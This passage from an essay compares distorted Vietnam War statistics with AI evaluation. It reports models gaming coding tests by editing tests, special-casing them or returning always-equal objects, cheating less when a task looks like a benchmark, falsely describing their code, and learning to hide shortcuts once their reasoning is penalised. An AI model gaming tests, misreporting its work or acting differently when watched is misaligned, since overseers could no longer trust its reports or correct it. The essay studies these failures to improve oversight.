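Ben Connable (2012), an analyst at the research organisation RAND and a former Marine intelligence officer, thinks armies should stop building such totals. In *Embracing the Fog of War* he argues that insurgencies are too local and too complicated for central headquarters to measure with standard indicators. A drop in attacks may mean that the guerrillas have lost a district, or that they have won it and no longer need to fight. People on the spot often know which, but that knowledge is lost when headquarters adds their figure to everyone else's. Connable would have each level of command write its own assessment explaining what the local numbers mean, and send the numbers and the explanation up together.

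The HES forms partly support his argument. They had a page where the adviser could explain a sudden change or object to a question. The senior adviser in the province could add an opinion of how reliable the district's reports were, including how experienced its adviser was. Connable wants this kind of context. According to the manuals in the National Archives, staff in Saigon read and answered the remarks, but the remarks did not affect the grades, and Saigon destroyed its copies of the forms after 90 days, though the letter grades lasted much longer.

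Still, somebody in Washington had to divide money among more than 40 provinces, and nobody can read 12,000 narratives a month. Whoever summarised them would be aggregating too, by a method that no outsider could check or repeat. Narratives are also easy to inflate. The strongest point against Connable may be that Dell and Querubín could reanalyse the HES data more than 40 years later only because the data, unlike narratives, was standardised.

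His critique is stronger against the single percentage than against central collection. Both reanalyses relied on data from individual hamlets, which the headline figure could not have supplied. An overseer can keep the standard questions, read the remarks for any district whose figures move sharply, and use the national total as a guide to where to look. MACV had nearly all the pieces of such a system, but it mostly sent the total up to people who didn't have time to look further.

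### Averages and rare failures in AI

A benchmark score is also an average, usually the share of tasks a model completes. In November 2026 Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. They built it from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 86 per cent when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

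At 97 per cent, a model gets about 16 of the 544 questions wrong on any one try. If it always failed the same 16, it would still score 97 per cent when consistency was required. Instead it scores 86 per cent, which means it gets about 76 questions wrong at least some of the time. Because the failures vary between tries, a user cannot learn a short list of things to avoid. Five independent tries with a 97 per cent chance each would all succeed 86 per cent of the time (0.97⁵), but real tries are not independent, and some of the fall comes from the changes in wording.

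The errors were also unevenly spread across subjects, with visual perception accounting for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. As with the provinces, the average is accurate but describes hardly any individual user. A company that uses a model only for text could reasonably expect fewer errors than the average, and one that uses it to read charts should expect more.

Averages are least useful when failures differ in cost. Suppose two coding agents each attempt 1,000 tasks. The first fails 10 times, and each failure costs $10 to fix. The second fails 5 times, but one of those failures deletes a customer database, which costs $100,000. The second agent has the better score, 99.5 per cent against 99.0, but does about a thousand times as much damage ($100,040 against $100). The HES worksheet had the same flaw, since it gave a guerrilla unit the same weight as a public works project.

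A benchmark may easily miss such a failure. If an agent does something disastrous once in 1,000 tasks, a test of 500 tasks has a 61 per cent chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of containing no disasters. A developer can then honestly report "no serious failures in 500 tasks", even though customers who give the agent a million tasks should expect about a thousand disasters.

A high average can also reassure people too much when tasks are long. If an agent has probability p of getting each step right, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the task, then it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99 per cent per step, it finishes 37 per cent of 100-step tasks. To finish 90 per cent of them, it needs 99.9 per cent per step. Raising the step score by 0.9 points, which would look negligible on a chart, more than doubles the number of finished tasks.

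Real agents notice and fix some of their mistakes, which makes the formula too pessimistic. An agent that errs on 1 per cent of steps but repairs nine errors out of ten has an effective step accuracy of 99.9 per cent. Errors also tend to cluster. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks of 100 steps each and gets 100 of the 10,000 steps wrong. It completes 99 tasks if all the errors fall in one task, but none if every task contains one uncorrected error. The step score is 99 per cent in both cases, so an overseer needs the results for each task to tell them apart.

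## When pursuing the number changes the work

Inflated, falsified, selective and badly averaged figures all misrepresent the work. An accurate figure can also do harm if people choose their work to raise it.

These harms can be distinguished by whether correcting the record would repair them. Replacing Schwarzkopf's invented 250 with an honest estimate would have repaired most of the damage, since the invented number hadn't changed the battle. But if a commander sends a platoon on a needless mission to find someone to kill, the report of the resulting deaths may be accurate in every detail, and correcting a report can't undo them.

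### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, stated his law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Officials had hoped to steer the money supply using a relationship they had observed in past data, but the relationship broke down. Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its better-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Askonas applies this version to the body count.

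In a 1976 paper on evaluating social programmes, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more officials use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more it will attract "corruption pressures", and the more apt it will be "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The corruption pressures include pressure to report falsely, and distorting the processes means changing the work itself. One of Campbell's examples was the Vietnam body count, which he thought had given the military a new goal of having bodies to count.

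Both original laws describe tendencies. Strathern's sentence is stricter and, taken literally, too strong. Officers' careers depended on the hamlet grades, yet the grades still recorded the losses of early 1968.

### Patrols among the fishing boats

In 1964 American advisers to the South Vietnamese navy began judging its coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched each month for weapons and other contraband. Under pressure for more searches, the crews concentrated on waters crowded with fishing boats, where they could search many quickly, instead of places where they were more likely to find the enemy. Moïse takes the case from the memoirs of Thoai Hovanky, who had commanded the patrols.

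In an invented example, a crew is scored on how many boats it searches. It can search 60 boats a day in crowded waters, where 1 boat in 1,000 carries weapons, or 10 a day on a quieter stretch of coast, where 1 in 50 does. In 100 days it would find 6 shipments from 6,000 searches in the crowded waters, or 20 shipments from 1,000 searches on the quieter stretch. Moving to the crowded waters would multiply its score by six and cut its finds by 70 per cent.

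An inspector on deck could have confirmed all 6,000 searches. The number of searches was probably a fair guide to how hard crews were working until they began choosing their waters to raise it. Counting seizures would have been better but still imperfect, because a patrol that frightens smugglers away has nothing to seize.

The evidence is one commander's memoir, published in 2021, and he had some reason to blame the American advisers' measure for any failings of his patrols. But that measure would have rewarded the move even if he misremembered its extent.

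### Operation Speedy Express

From December 1968 to May 1969, the US Army's 9th Infantry Division carried out Operation Speedy Express in the Mekong Delta, one of the most densely populated parts of South Vietnam. Its commander for most of that time was Major General Julian Ewell, whom Askonas calls a body count enthusiast. The division reported 10,899 enemy dead and 2,579 captured, but recovered only 748 weapons.

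That is one weapon for every 14.6 dead, or one for every 18 people killed or captured. Soldiers usually carry weapons and farmers usually do not, so the ratio suggested that many of the dead had been farmers. The Army's report on the operation gave another explanation. It said the division had made many of its kills at night or from the air, when troops could not easily collect weapons, and that many guerrillas had no weapon of their own.

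The ratio alone can't settle this. It can be written as

weapons ÷ reported dead = s × a × c

where s is the share of the reported dead who really were enemy fighters, a the share of those fighters who were armed, and c the share of their weapons that the troops recovered. For Speedy Express the product is 748 ÷ 10,899, or about 0.07. If half the fighters were armed and all the reported dead were fighters, the troops recovered 14 per cent of the weapons. If only half the reported dead were fighters, they recovered 27 per cent. Neither figure is absurd for an operation that relied heavily on helicopters.

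Other evidence points to many civilian deaths. In 1970 an anonymous sergeant from the division wrote to Westmoreland that demands for a high body count were leading units to kill civilians and report them as enemy. In June 1972 *Newsweek* published an investigation by Kevin Buckley, who had visited the area with a colleague, Alexander Shimkin. It quoted an American official's estimate that perhaps 5,000 of the dead were non-combatants. The Army's Inspector General then investigated. He found no way to establish an exact number, but thought a fairly solid case could be made for 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. The Army did not publish that estimate, and it became widely known only when the journalist Nick Turse wrote about it in 2008.

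If the division's count included 5,000 civilians, there was one weapon for every 7.9 of the remaining dead, or one for every 5.2 if it included 7,000. So the Army's explanation may also have been partly true, or the division may have invented some of the deaths.

The distinction matters a great deal here because an invented body is only a false report, while a dead farmer counted as an enemy is also a death that the count may have helped to cause. How much it helped is uncertain, because a general who used that much firepower in the crowded Delta would have killed many civilians however results were measured. The sergeant's letter is the most direct evidence that the demand for numbers affected whom the soldiers shot.

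According to Askonas, pacification officials were furious because the operation had undone years of their work, but Abrams promoted Ewell and gave him a higher command. Askonas also describes a less visible effect across the Army. Field commanders usually held their posts for six or twelve months, too short to show results from building roads or local government. They could raise the body count in that time, so they had a reason to neglect pacification and go looking for fights. Askonas thinks the count would have stayed valuable if MACV could have gathered it in secret, which is almost exactly Goodhart's point.

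### Reward hacking on a coding task

In one common way of training an AI model, a program scores each of the model's attempts at a task. The training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the high-scoring ones. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

Suppose a model is being trained to write a function that tells whether a number is prime, and three automatic tests check the function's answers for 7, 8 and 11. The model could write a proper function. It could also write one that answers "yes" for 7 and 11 and "no" for everything else, or edit the tests so that they accept any answer. Each approach earns the full reward, so training reinforces whichever one the model uses, and in every case the model can truthfully report that all the tests pass.

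*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an early case that resembles the navy's patrols. A program learning to play a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting power-ups that earned points and never finished the race.

### Tests that only a cheat can pass

A hacked pass and an honest pass look the same in a score, so hacking is hard to count. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by building tasks that can't be passed honestly. They had a model change the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. In one task, the program must count the numbers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many odd digits as even ones. Between 10 and 20, the only such numbers divisible by 3 are 12 and 18, so the correct answer is 2. The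 altered test accepts only 3, so every correct program fails it.

In the "one-off" version of the benchmark, the researchers changed a single expected answer like this. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added one that contradicted it. They told the models to follow the description, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to modify the tests. Any pass therefore meant the model had disobeyed its instructions.

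OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9 per cent of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming puzzles. GPT-5 may have passed some of the one-off tasks because it took the altered test for a late change to the requirements. That cannot explain its passes on the conflicting tasks, which require two different answers to the same question, because no function can give both without cheating.

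The models edited tests, or wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected result. Some of this code counted how often the test had called the function, so it could answer differently the second time. Other code returned an object programmed to equal anything. OpenAI's models used all four methods, while Anthropic's mostly edited the tests.

These rates are much higher than one should expect in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. They also depended heavily on the conditions:

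- On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under a loosely worded prompt and 1 per cent under the strictest one. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the stricter wording lowered its rate only from 66 to 54 per cent.
- Letting models resubmit after a failure raised the average cheating rate on those SWE-bench tasks from 33 to 38 per cent.
- Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks.
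- Giving GPT-5 a phrase it could submit to stop and call for a human cut its rate from 54 to 9 per cent. The same option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

The last result suggests that much of GPT-5's cheating came from having no acceptable way to fail. Lavelle's intelligence analysts were in a similar position when they had to choose among four kinds of enemy reaction, none of which had occurred.

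### Whether newer models cheat less

Results from 2026 are mixed. Rogero reports that the coding company Cursor used a model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. The auditing model classified 63 per cent of the successful attempts as ones where Claude had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic all tried forbidden or unintended routes in tests that required them to find hidden strings of text by hacking into simulated systems. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 per cent of cases.

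Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45 per cent of the time on Anthropic's impossible coding tasks, and the later Claude Mythos Preview did so 37.5 per cent of the time. An instruction against hacking lowered the rates to 37.5 and 20 per cent respectively, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

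Developers also want to lower cheating rates, so the same doubt applies when those rates fall. In November, a researcher who posts as peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time on an unfinished benchmark, against about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best. But in one test environment, Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 per cent of attempts when a line at the start of the prompt stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and in 34 per cent without that line. The line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without it and 53 per cent with it.

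Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in an ordinary benchmark task that nobody had designed as a trap. peralice spent a couple of days on this work and calls all of the findings tentative. If they hold up, part of the improvement is the model behaving better in tests it can recognise, and the published rate will understate the rate in everyday use.

Both harms also occurred together in one of the tests. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in its code, then described the code as using slightly different numbers from the ones it contained. At first peralice believed the description and thought the grader had made a mistake. *Why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, found a correlation across many models between cheating on tasks and making up plausible answers to impossible questions. Its evidence for a common cause is weak, as the paper acknowledges, because some developers may take more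 care over both problems. Still, an overseer who catches a model doing one has some reason to check for the other.

### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

A model can also pass the tests without any trick and still produce unwanted work. An open-source project's *maintainers* review proposed changes and decide which to merge. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

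On those figures, an agent that scored 60 per cent on the benchmark would finish about 30 per cent of tasks to a maintainer's satisfaction. METR warns against reading this as a limit on what the agents could do, because they had no chance to get comments and revise their work, as a human programmer would. The agents also dated from 2024 and 2025.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tries to build maintainers' judgement into the score. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, recruited more than 20 open-source developers, each of whom spent over 40 hours on every task. They wrote down what they would require of a change to their own projects. For example, a programmer who fixes a bug in one place should notice the same bug in neighbouring code, and any new tests should be able to catch a mistake. A solution that fails a requirement the maintainer considers essential gets zero.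 Any other solution gets a weighted total of the requirements it meets.

When Cognition released FrontierCode in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5 per cent, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1 per cent for Fable 5.2. By then models were scoring above 95 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Stricter grading explains only part of the gap, because FrontierCode's tasks are also larger.

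It would be a mistake to read 45.5 per cent as the share of changes a maintainer would merge. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, which describes the first version, keep the score separate from the pass rate, the share of solutions that meet every essential requirement. The two are related by

score = pass rate × average mark of the solutions that pass

No mark exceeds 100 per cent, so the pass rate must be at least as high as the score. If the passing solutions averaged 80 per cent, Opus 5.5's pass rate would be about 57 per cent.

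FrontierCode is harder to satisfy by accident than a handful of tests, but it is still a fixed list of requirements used as a proxy for a maintainer's opinion. If developers train their models to meet such lists, Goodhart's law predicts that scores will rise faster than code quality. Replacing a task that no longer measures quality well would then take an expert another 40 hours.

### Penalising what a model writes about its shortcuts

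Developers read a model's written reasoning to find out whether it took a shortcut. An obvious next step is to lower the score whenever the reasoning mentions one. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google did this by accident when a penalty meant for the shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the effect in a small training run that was not part of any released model. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

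A developer who tracked hacking by its vocabulary would have thought it had fallen by more than half, when it had increased. If the 26 per cent increase is a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. That fall is much smaller than the 61 per cent drop in vocabulary, probably because the model also wrote less about the shortcuts it did mention.

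Penalizing a model for mentioning shortcuts can train it to take them silently. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point and mentioning a shortcut loses 2. On a task the model can't solve properly, an honest failure scores 0, a shortcut it mentions scores −1, and a silent shortcut scores 1. The penalty was supposed to make shortcuts score worse than honest failure, but it does that only when the model mentions them. The model doesn't need to plan to conceal anything. Some attempts happen to leave out the mention, and training makes those attempts more common because they score higher.

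In a similar run where Google hid the reasoning from the scoring, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty very likely caused the decline in the penalised run. It is less clear that the penalty caused the extra hacking, since training on tests that a model can exploit tends to increase hacking anyway. Rogero cites earlier OpenAI research with a similar result, in which models trained under a penalty for suspicious reasoning could learn to hide it and keep hacking. Google cites the penalised run as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

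McNamara once deliberately tried to stop unfavorable reporting. In October 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau issued a memorandum that used the kind of statistics he treated as authoritative to show that the war was going badly. Moïse reports that McNamara was furious and asked Rusk to make sure it never happened again. His demand could discourage similar memoranda, but it could not change the trends this one described, and by December he was admitting that the war was going badly.

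## Why reports drift from the facts, and whether the same causes act on AI

Most of the Vietnam figures that turned out wrong were wrong in the direction that suited whoever reported them. Units reported too many enemy dead, and MACV reported too few enemy soldiers still alive. A short argument explains this without assuming that the people involved were unusually dishonest:

1. The reporter gains from a good figure.
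2. The overseer can seldom check it.
3. The rules for reporting leave room for judgement.
4. The overseer also prefers good news.

If all of this is true, reports should drift towards whatever counts as good news, such as a lower estimate of enemy strength. A motive, a lack of checks and loose rules are enough to bias reports, and an overseer who welcomes the result has no reason to push back as the bias grows. A growing bias does the most damage because it distorts the trend as well as the level.

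### What the reporter gains

Officers whose promotion depended on the body count had an obvious reason to report a high one. But some Vietnam figures were wrong in ways that hurt the people who supplied them. South Vietnam's reports of its own dead left out men who died of their wounds, which made its army look idle. After American forces withdrew, the small American office that replaced MACV underestimated South Vietnamese combat deaths by something like a factor of two, according to Moïse. The programmers METR studied overestimated how much AI had helped them, though they had nothing to gain by it. So people can misreport without a motive. A motive matters because it leads thousands of reporters to err in the same direction, so their errors add up.

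This premise extends to AI because the argument only requires that favourable reports become more common when they are rewarded, and training has that effect directly. If a grader awards a point whenever a model's final message reports that the tests passed, training makes such messages more common. The best objection is that a model has no career and perhaps wants nothing, so nothing can tempt it, but the effect of training doesn't depend on what the model wants. However, training strengthens behaviour that a model already shows at least occasionally, so if a model never falsely claimed success during training, the grader would have no false claims to reward.

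The premise applies to development teams and companies without any analogy. Their members have careers, and many own shares.

### When exaggeration pays

MACV could seldom check a body count, but its weekly and monthly totals of Americans killed were quite accurate. According to Moïse, the figures for weapons captured by each side in the early 1960s were also much more reliable than those for Viet Cong losses. An American who died had a name and a family who would notice a mistake, and a captured rifle could be stored for someone else to count. Officials and commanders had reasons to want all these numbers to look good, so motive alone can't explain why some were more accurate than others.

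A simple formula shows how checking and motive interact. Suppose a reporter gains b by exaggerating (b stands here for the benefit, not the bias), the overseer audits a share q of reports, and anyone caught pays a penalty f. On average exaggeration is worth b − qf, so it pays when

b > q × f

Suppose a reporter gains b = 1 by exaggerating and loses f = 5 if the report is audited. Audits must then cover more than 20 per cent of reports to make exaggerating worse than reporting accurately. If they cover 10 per cent, the reporter gains 0.5 on average by exaggerating.

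This assumes that a reporter who is caught keeps the original gain. If the overseer takes it back, the threshold falls to b/(b + f), or about 17 per cent. The threshold rises if honest reporters are penalised. Suppose a reporter loses 1 by giving an honest low figure, perhaps because a superior thinks less of him. Exaggerating then leaves him 2 better off than honesty would, and the overseer must audit 40 per cent of reports. Vietnam was closer to this case. Sergeant Bumgarner paid a fine of $582 for three murders he had reported as enemy dead. Major Knight received bad performance ratings after he objected to false bombing records.

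Many officers reported honestly when it cost them something, so the formula describes a temptation and does not predict what any one person will do. It is more literal for AI training, which really does favour whatever scores better on average. Suppose a grader misses a share m of false claims of success. A false claim that gets through earns 1, one that the grader catches loses p, and an honest report of failure earns 0. A false claim then earns m − (1 − m)p on average, so honesty scores better only if

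p > m / (1 − m)

| Share of false claims the grader misses (m) | Penalty needed (p), where success earns 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

A developer with a good grader needs only a mild penalty for the false claims it catches, but if the grader misses nine false claims in ten, the penalty has to be nine times as large as the reward for success.

A very large penalty can discourage truthful reports of success, because graders sometimes reject true claims as well as accepting false ones. If the penalty is 9 and the grader wrongly rejects 10 per cent of true claims, a model that succeeds and says so earns an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as if it reported failure every time. Improving the grader avoids this problem, so it usually helps more than raising the penalty.

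### Room in the rules

MACV's early list of enemy units shows how much a reporter can shape a figure while following a rule. Soon after the headquarters opened in 1962, its officers listed the Viet Cong units they considered confirmed, totaling about 20,000 troops. They knew the list was incomplete, because reliable information about a new unit normally arrived long after it formed. General Paul Harkins, MACV's first commander, and his intelligence chief wanted the enemy to look weak, and by Moïse's account they tried to keep upward revisions small.

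Westmoreland replaced Harkins in June 1964, and a month later the enemy strength figures rose substantially. The American ambassador explained that they now included units whose existence MACV had suspected for years. Apparently the new command was more willing to call a unit confirmed. Westmoreland himself blocked an increase in 1967, so timing probably mattered more than character. A new commander can benefit from a high starting figure because it makes his later ones look better.

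Stricter rules are the natural remedy, and they can do harm too. The metric "boats searched" left a South Vietnamese patrol almost no room for judgement, and its crews responded by searching the wrong boats. Lavelle's analysts had a form so strict that they could not use it to record what had happened.

In AI, some questions leave much more room for interpretation than others. A programmer can settle whether the tests passed by checking a log, but whether Claude led a project is much more a matter of judgment. The most important questions, such as whether a model is safe enough to release, tend to leave the most room for interpretation, since nobody has yet found a count that answers them.

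### Measures that inform and measures that motivate

Even a perfectly clear rule can lead people to do the wrong work. Blanken and Lepore's model helps explain why. In it, the overseer uses a measure's level to judge how the war is going, while the officers use its slope, meaning how much it rises with a little more effort, to decide what to work on.

A measure that is accurate at the start can still reward officers for less useful work, as an invented example shows. Suppose real success stands at 40 on a scale of 100. Measure A always reads 20 points too high, so it shows 60, while measure B correctly shows 40. Each month, officers can either carry out raids, which add 1 point to real success, or support local government, which adds 3. Measure A rises by the same amount as real success, but measure B rises by 4 after a month of raids and stays the same after a month of supporting local government.

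| After ten months | Officers choose | Real success | Measure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure A | Local government | 70 | 90 |
| Measure B | Raids | 50 | 80 |

An overseer who knows about the constant error in A can subtract it, but one who trusts B will believe that success has doubled when it has risen by only a quarter. If the overseer would have changed strategy or ended the war after a gain of only 10 points, trusting B prolongs the war. A poorly chosen measure can therefore prolong a war by making the officers less effective and hiding this from the person who could stop them.

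This account of Vietnam is plausible but incomplete, because Washington did not depend on a single measure. The CIA often disagreed with MACV, and many senior officials had serious doubts. The war went on anyway, which suggests that better figures alone would not have ended it.

Holmström and Milgrom (1991) studied a more general version of the problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. If a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the rest. The employer may do better with weaker rewards, or even a flat salary. MACV could have followed this advice by no longer promoting officers for their body counts.

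AI developers have no exact equivalent of a flat salary, because a model learns nothing from a reward that never varies. They can instead measure more of what they care about, or train less intensively on tasks they measure badly.

### The memorandum of October 1963

The State Department memorandum that infuriated McNamara in October 1963 is a good test of whether overseers prefer good news. As Prados recounts in *State Department Intelligence in the Vietnam War*, it came from the department's small Bureau of Intelligence and Research, which then had one analyst for South Vietnam, Louis Sarris. Roger Hilsman, who had recently left the bureau to run the department's Far East policy, thought the military was claiming progress where there was none and asked for a report on the statistics.

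Sarris relied on the American military's own reports, comparing them before and after a crisis that summer between South Vietnam's Buddhists and its president, Ngo Dinh Diem. According to the abstract, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Viet Cong attacks had risen since July, while enemy casualties, weapons losses and defections had fallen. The government's military position might have slipped back to where it had been six months to a year earlier.

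The abstract warned that the statistics were "neither thoroughly trustworthy nor entirely satisfactory as criteria", but this weakens the conclusion less than one might expect. If South Vietnamese officers exaggerated by a steady amount, the exaggeration would have cancelled out in the comparison, and if they exaggerated more over time, the real decline was worse than the one Sarris found. When reports lean towards good news, a bad trend is therefore stronger evidence than a good one.

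The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent McNamara a long complaint that stressed their expertise and the inexperience of civilian analysts. McNamara forwarded it to Rusk and wrote that "the matter will die" if Rusk would tell him that the State Department did not issue military appraisals without seeking the Pentagon's views.

Rusk called in Sarris and Thomas Hughes, the bureau's director (not the Senator Hughes of the Lavelle affair). Hughes told Rusk that he had not taken the job to be told what to report. Rusk nevertheless gave McNamara the assurance, in McNamara's own words, and added that he had ordered his staff to coordinate such memoranda with the Pentagon. In *INR'S Vietnam Study in Context*, Hughes recalls that McNamara and the Chiefs had wanted him and his colleagues reprimanded, if not fired.

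The order's effect is not entirely clear. Prados concludes that it meant nothing in practice, while Hughes writes that the bureau did consult the Pentagon on such matters. Both may be right, since the bureau could have consulted the Pentagon without needing its permission. Lyndon Johnson, who became President in November, apparently read the memorandum in December. When Sarris wrote a very similar critique in late 1967, nobody complained.

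McNamara himself soon came to agree with its conclusion. In a memorandum to Johnson that December, reprinted in part in *Excerpt from the Pentagon Papers (1963–1964)*, he guessed that the countryside had been deteriorating since July, the month Sarris had identified. He blamed "our undue dependence on distorted Vietnamese reporting". That excuse is only partly convincing, because Sarris had detected the decline using reports the Pentagon already had.

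The military's own figures then worsened. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 1* notes that after Diem's overthrow in November, Washington discovered that conditions had been worse all along than reports indicated. MACV's report for 1963, which reached Washington by February, showed downward trends in almost every area. Yet by Moïse's account, Harkins kept pressing for favourable statistics until he left in June. A commander's preference for good news can evidently delay bad news without stopping it.

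### Whether McNamara really preferred good news

An overseer may reject bad news for a respectable reason. In early 1963 CIA drafters produced a fairly pessimistic estimate of South Vietnam's prospects, which Sarris's bureau thought was not pessimistic enough. John McCone, the CIA's director, ordered a complete rewrite and told the drafters to interview officials with Vietnam experience, mostly soldiers and CIA operations staff. The new version predicted great progress. It soon proved badly wrong, and McCone apologised to his estimators, as Prados relates. McCone may have thought that people on the spot knew best. But those people were the ones being overseen, so deferring to them had much the same effect as wanting good news.

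A more serious objection is that McNamara did not believe the good news. *The Fall of 1963*, a study of his plans for withdrawing American advisers, uses newly available documents to argue that he was not optimistic in private, though he did not think every intervention was bound to fail. In December 1965, when Johnson asked whether he meant that nothing the military did could guarantee victory, he replied, "That's right. We have been too optimistic" (quoted in Daddis).

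Officials may want a figure on the record even when they doubt it. Larsen argues in *Substitute for Victory* that political leaders have used performance measurements to show the press and the public that a war was succeeding. Hughes describes many officials in Washington who supported the war in public but opposed it in private memoranda to the President. Because the memoranda were confidential, their writers often did not know how many colleagues agreed. Hughes has a stake in this account, since he contrasts these officials with his own bureau, which signed its pessimistic papers and circulated them widely. But the officials' memoirs, which he lists, support what he says about their private doubts.

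The premise is therefore more convincing in a narrower form, that an overseer who must answer to others prefers good news in documents those others may read. McNamara's reaction fits this version well. Sarris's memorandum had circulated throughout the government, and McNamara's note to Rusk was about who could issue such papers, not whether the trends were real.

### Pressure on AI companies

Managers at AI companies answer to investors, customers and governments, so the narrower premise should apply to them. A company often uses the same figure to judge a model and to sell it. For example, Anthropic included Claude Fable 5.2's score on FrontierCode in the model's launch announcement in November 2026. A manager who read that score before the launch would have had reason to hope it was high, both because it would suggest the model was good and because it would help sell it.

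The pressure also affects safety commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and dropped a commitment to hold back more powerful models until it could show that its precautions were adequate. It argued that if one company stopped while less careful competitors carried on, the world could end up less safe. It also observed that governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. A government with those priorities may prefer reassuring reports from the companies it oversees.

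The change could still make honest reporting easier. Under the old commitment, a bad result on a safety test might have stopped a model's development, so everyone involved had a strong reason to avoid one. A bad result now harms the company less, which makes b in the formula smaller, but it may also have less effect on what the company does.

Companies also published plenty of unflattering results in 2026. The public knows about Google's accidental penalty, Anthropic's hacking rates and OpenAI's leaked benchmark answers because the companies reported them. MACV rarely volunteered anything comparable. These disclosures are evidence against a simple version of the premise, but they probably did the companies little harm, because competitors had the same problems. A better test would be whether a company publishes a result that makes its product look clearly worse than its rivals' just before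 a launch, but outsiders can seldom tell whether such a result exists.

When people's ratings supply the reward in training, an overseer's preference for good news can shape the model itself. A rater can express that preference by clicking on an answer, whereas McNamara had to write to Rusk to make his displeasure felt. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people sometimes preferred a convincingly written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. A developer who trains on such ratings rewards some of the agreeable errors.

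### How a model differs from an officer

An officer who hears that audits have begun may report more carefully the next day because he knows he could be caught. Auditing a released model informs the overseer and may deter the company, but it doesn't change how the model reports unless the developer uses the result in further training or tells the model about the audits. The habits the model learned in training can depend on whether a task looks like a test, as Fable 5.2's did.

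Overseers can investigate a model far more thoroughly than MACV could investigate a battalion. They can give 1,000 copies a task that has no solution, log everything the copies do, and count the false reports of success. They can then change one sentence in the instructions and repeat the test. This is the strongest reason to expect AI reports to be more accurate than the reports from Vietnam, at least where the overseer has access to the model and a clear way to tell success from failure.

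The volume of work reduces this advantage. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each file 20 reports a day, and employs five reviewers who each need ten minutes to check a report. In an eight-hour day, the reviewers can check 240 of the 20,000 reports, or 1.2 per cent. If a team gains from exaggerating a report and these checks are the only deterrent, the penalty would have to be more than 83 times the gain to discourage it. Software can check every report for simple facts, such as whether a test ran, but deciding whether the agent solved the right problem usually takes longer.

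A company could ask other models to do the checking. If the checkers are copies of the model that did the work, however, they are likely to share its mistakes. Their errors then fail to average out, as the errors of independent observers do. If each of n estimates is typically off by s, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the average is typically off by

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each estimate is typically off by 10 points, the average of 100 independent estimates is typically off by only 1. If the estimates come from 100 copies of a model whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by 7.1 points, and with 10,000 copies the error is still 7.1. The copies would also mostly agree with one another, which could easily persuade an overseer that they were right.

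Real models vary less predictably than this, and a copy with different instructions or better tools may catch errors the original missed. Similarity between copies also makes errors easier to correct, because a developer who trains a model out of a false habit changes every copy made from then on. MACV would have had to change the habits of thousands of officers, then do the same with their replacements.

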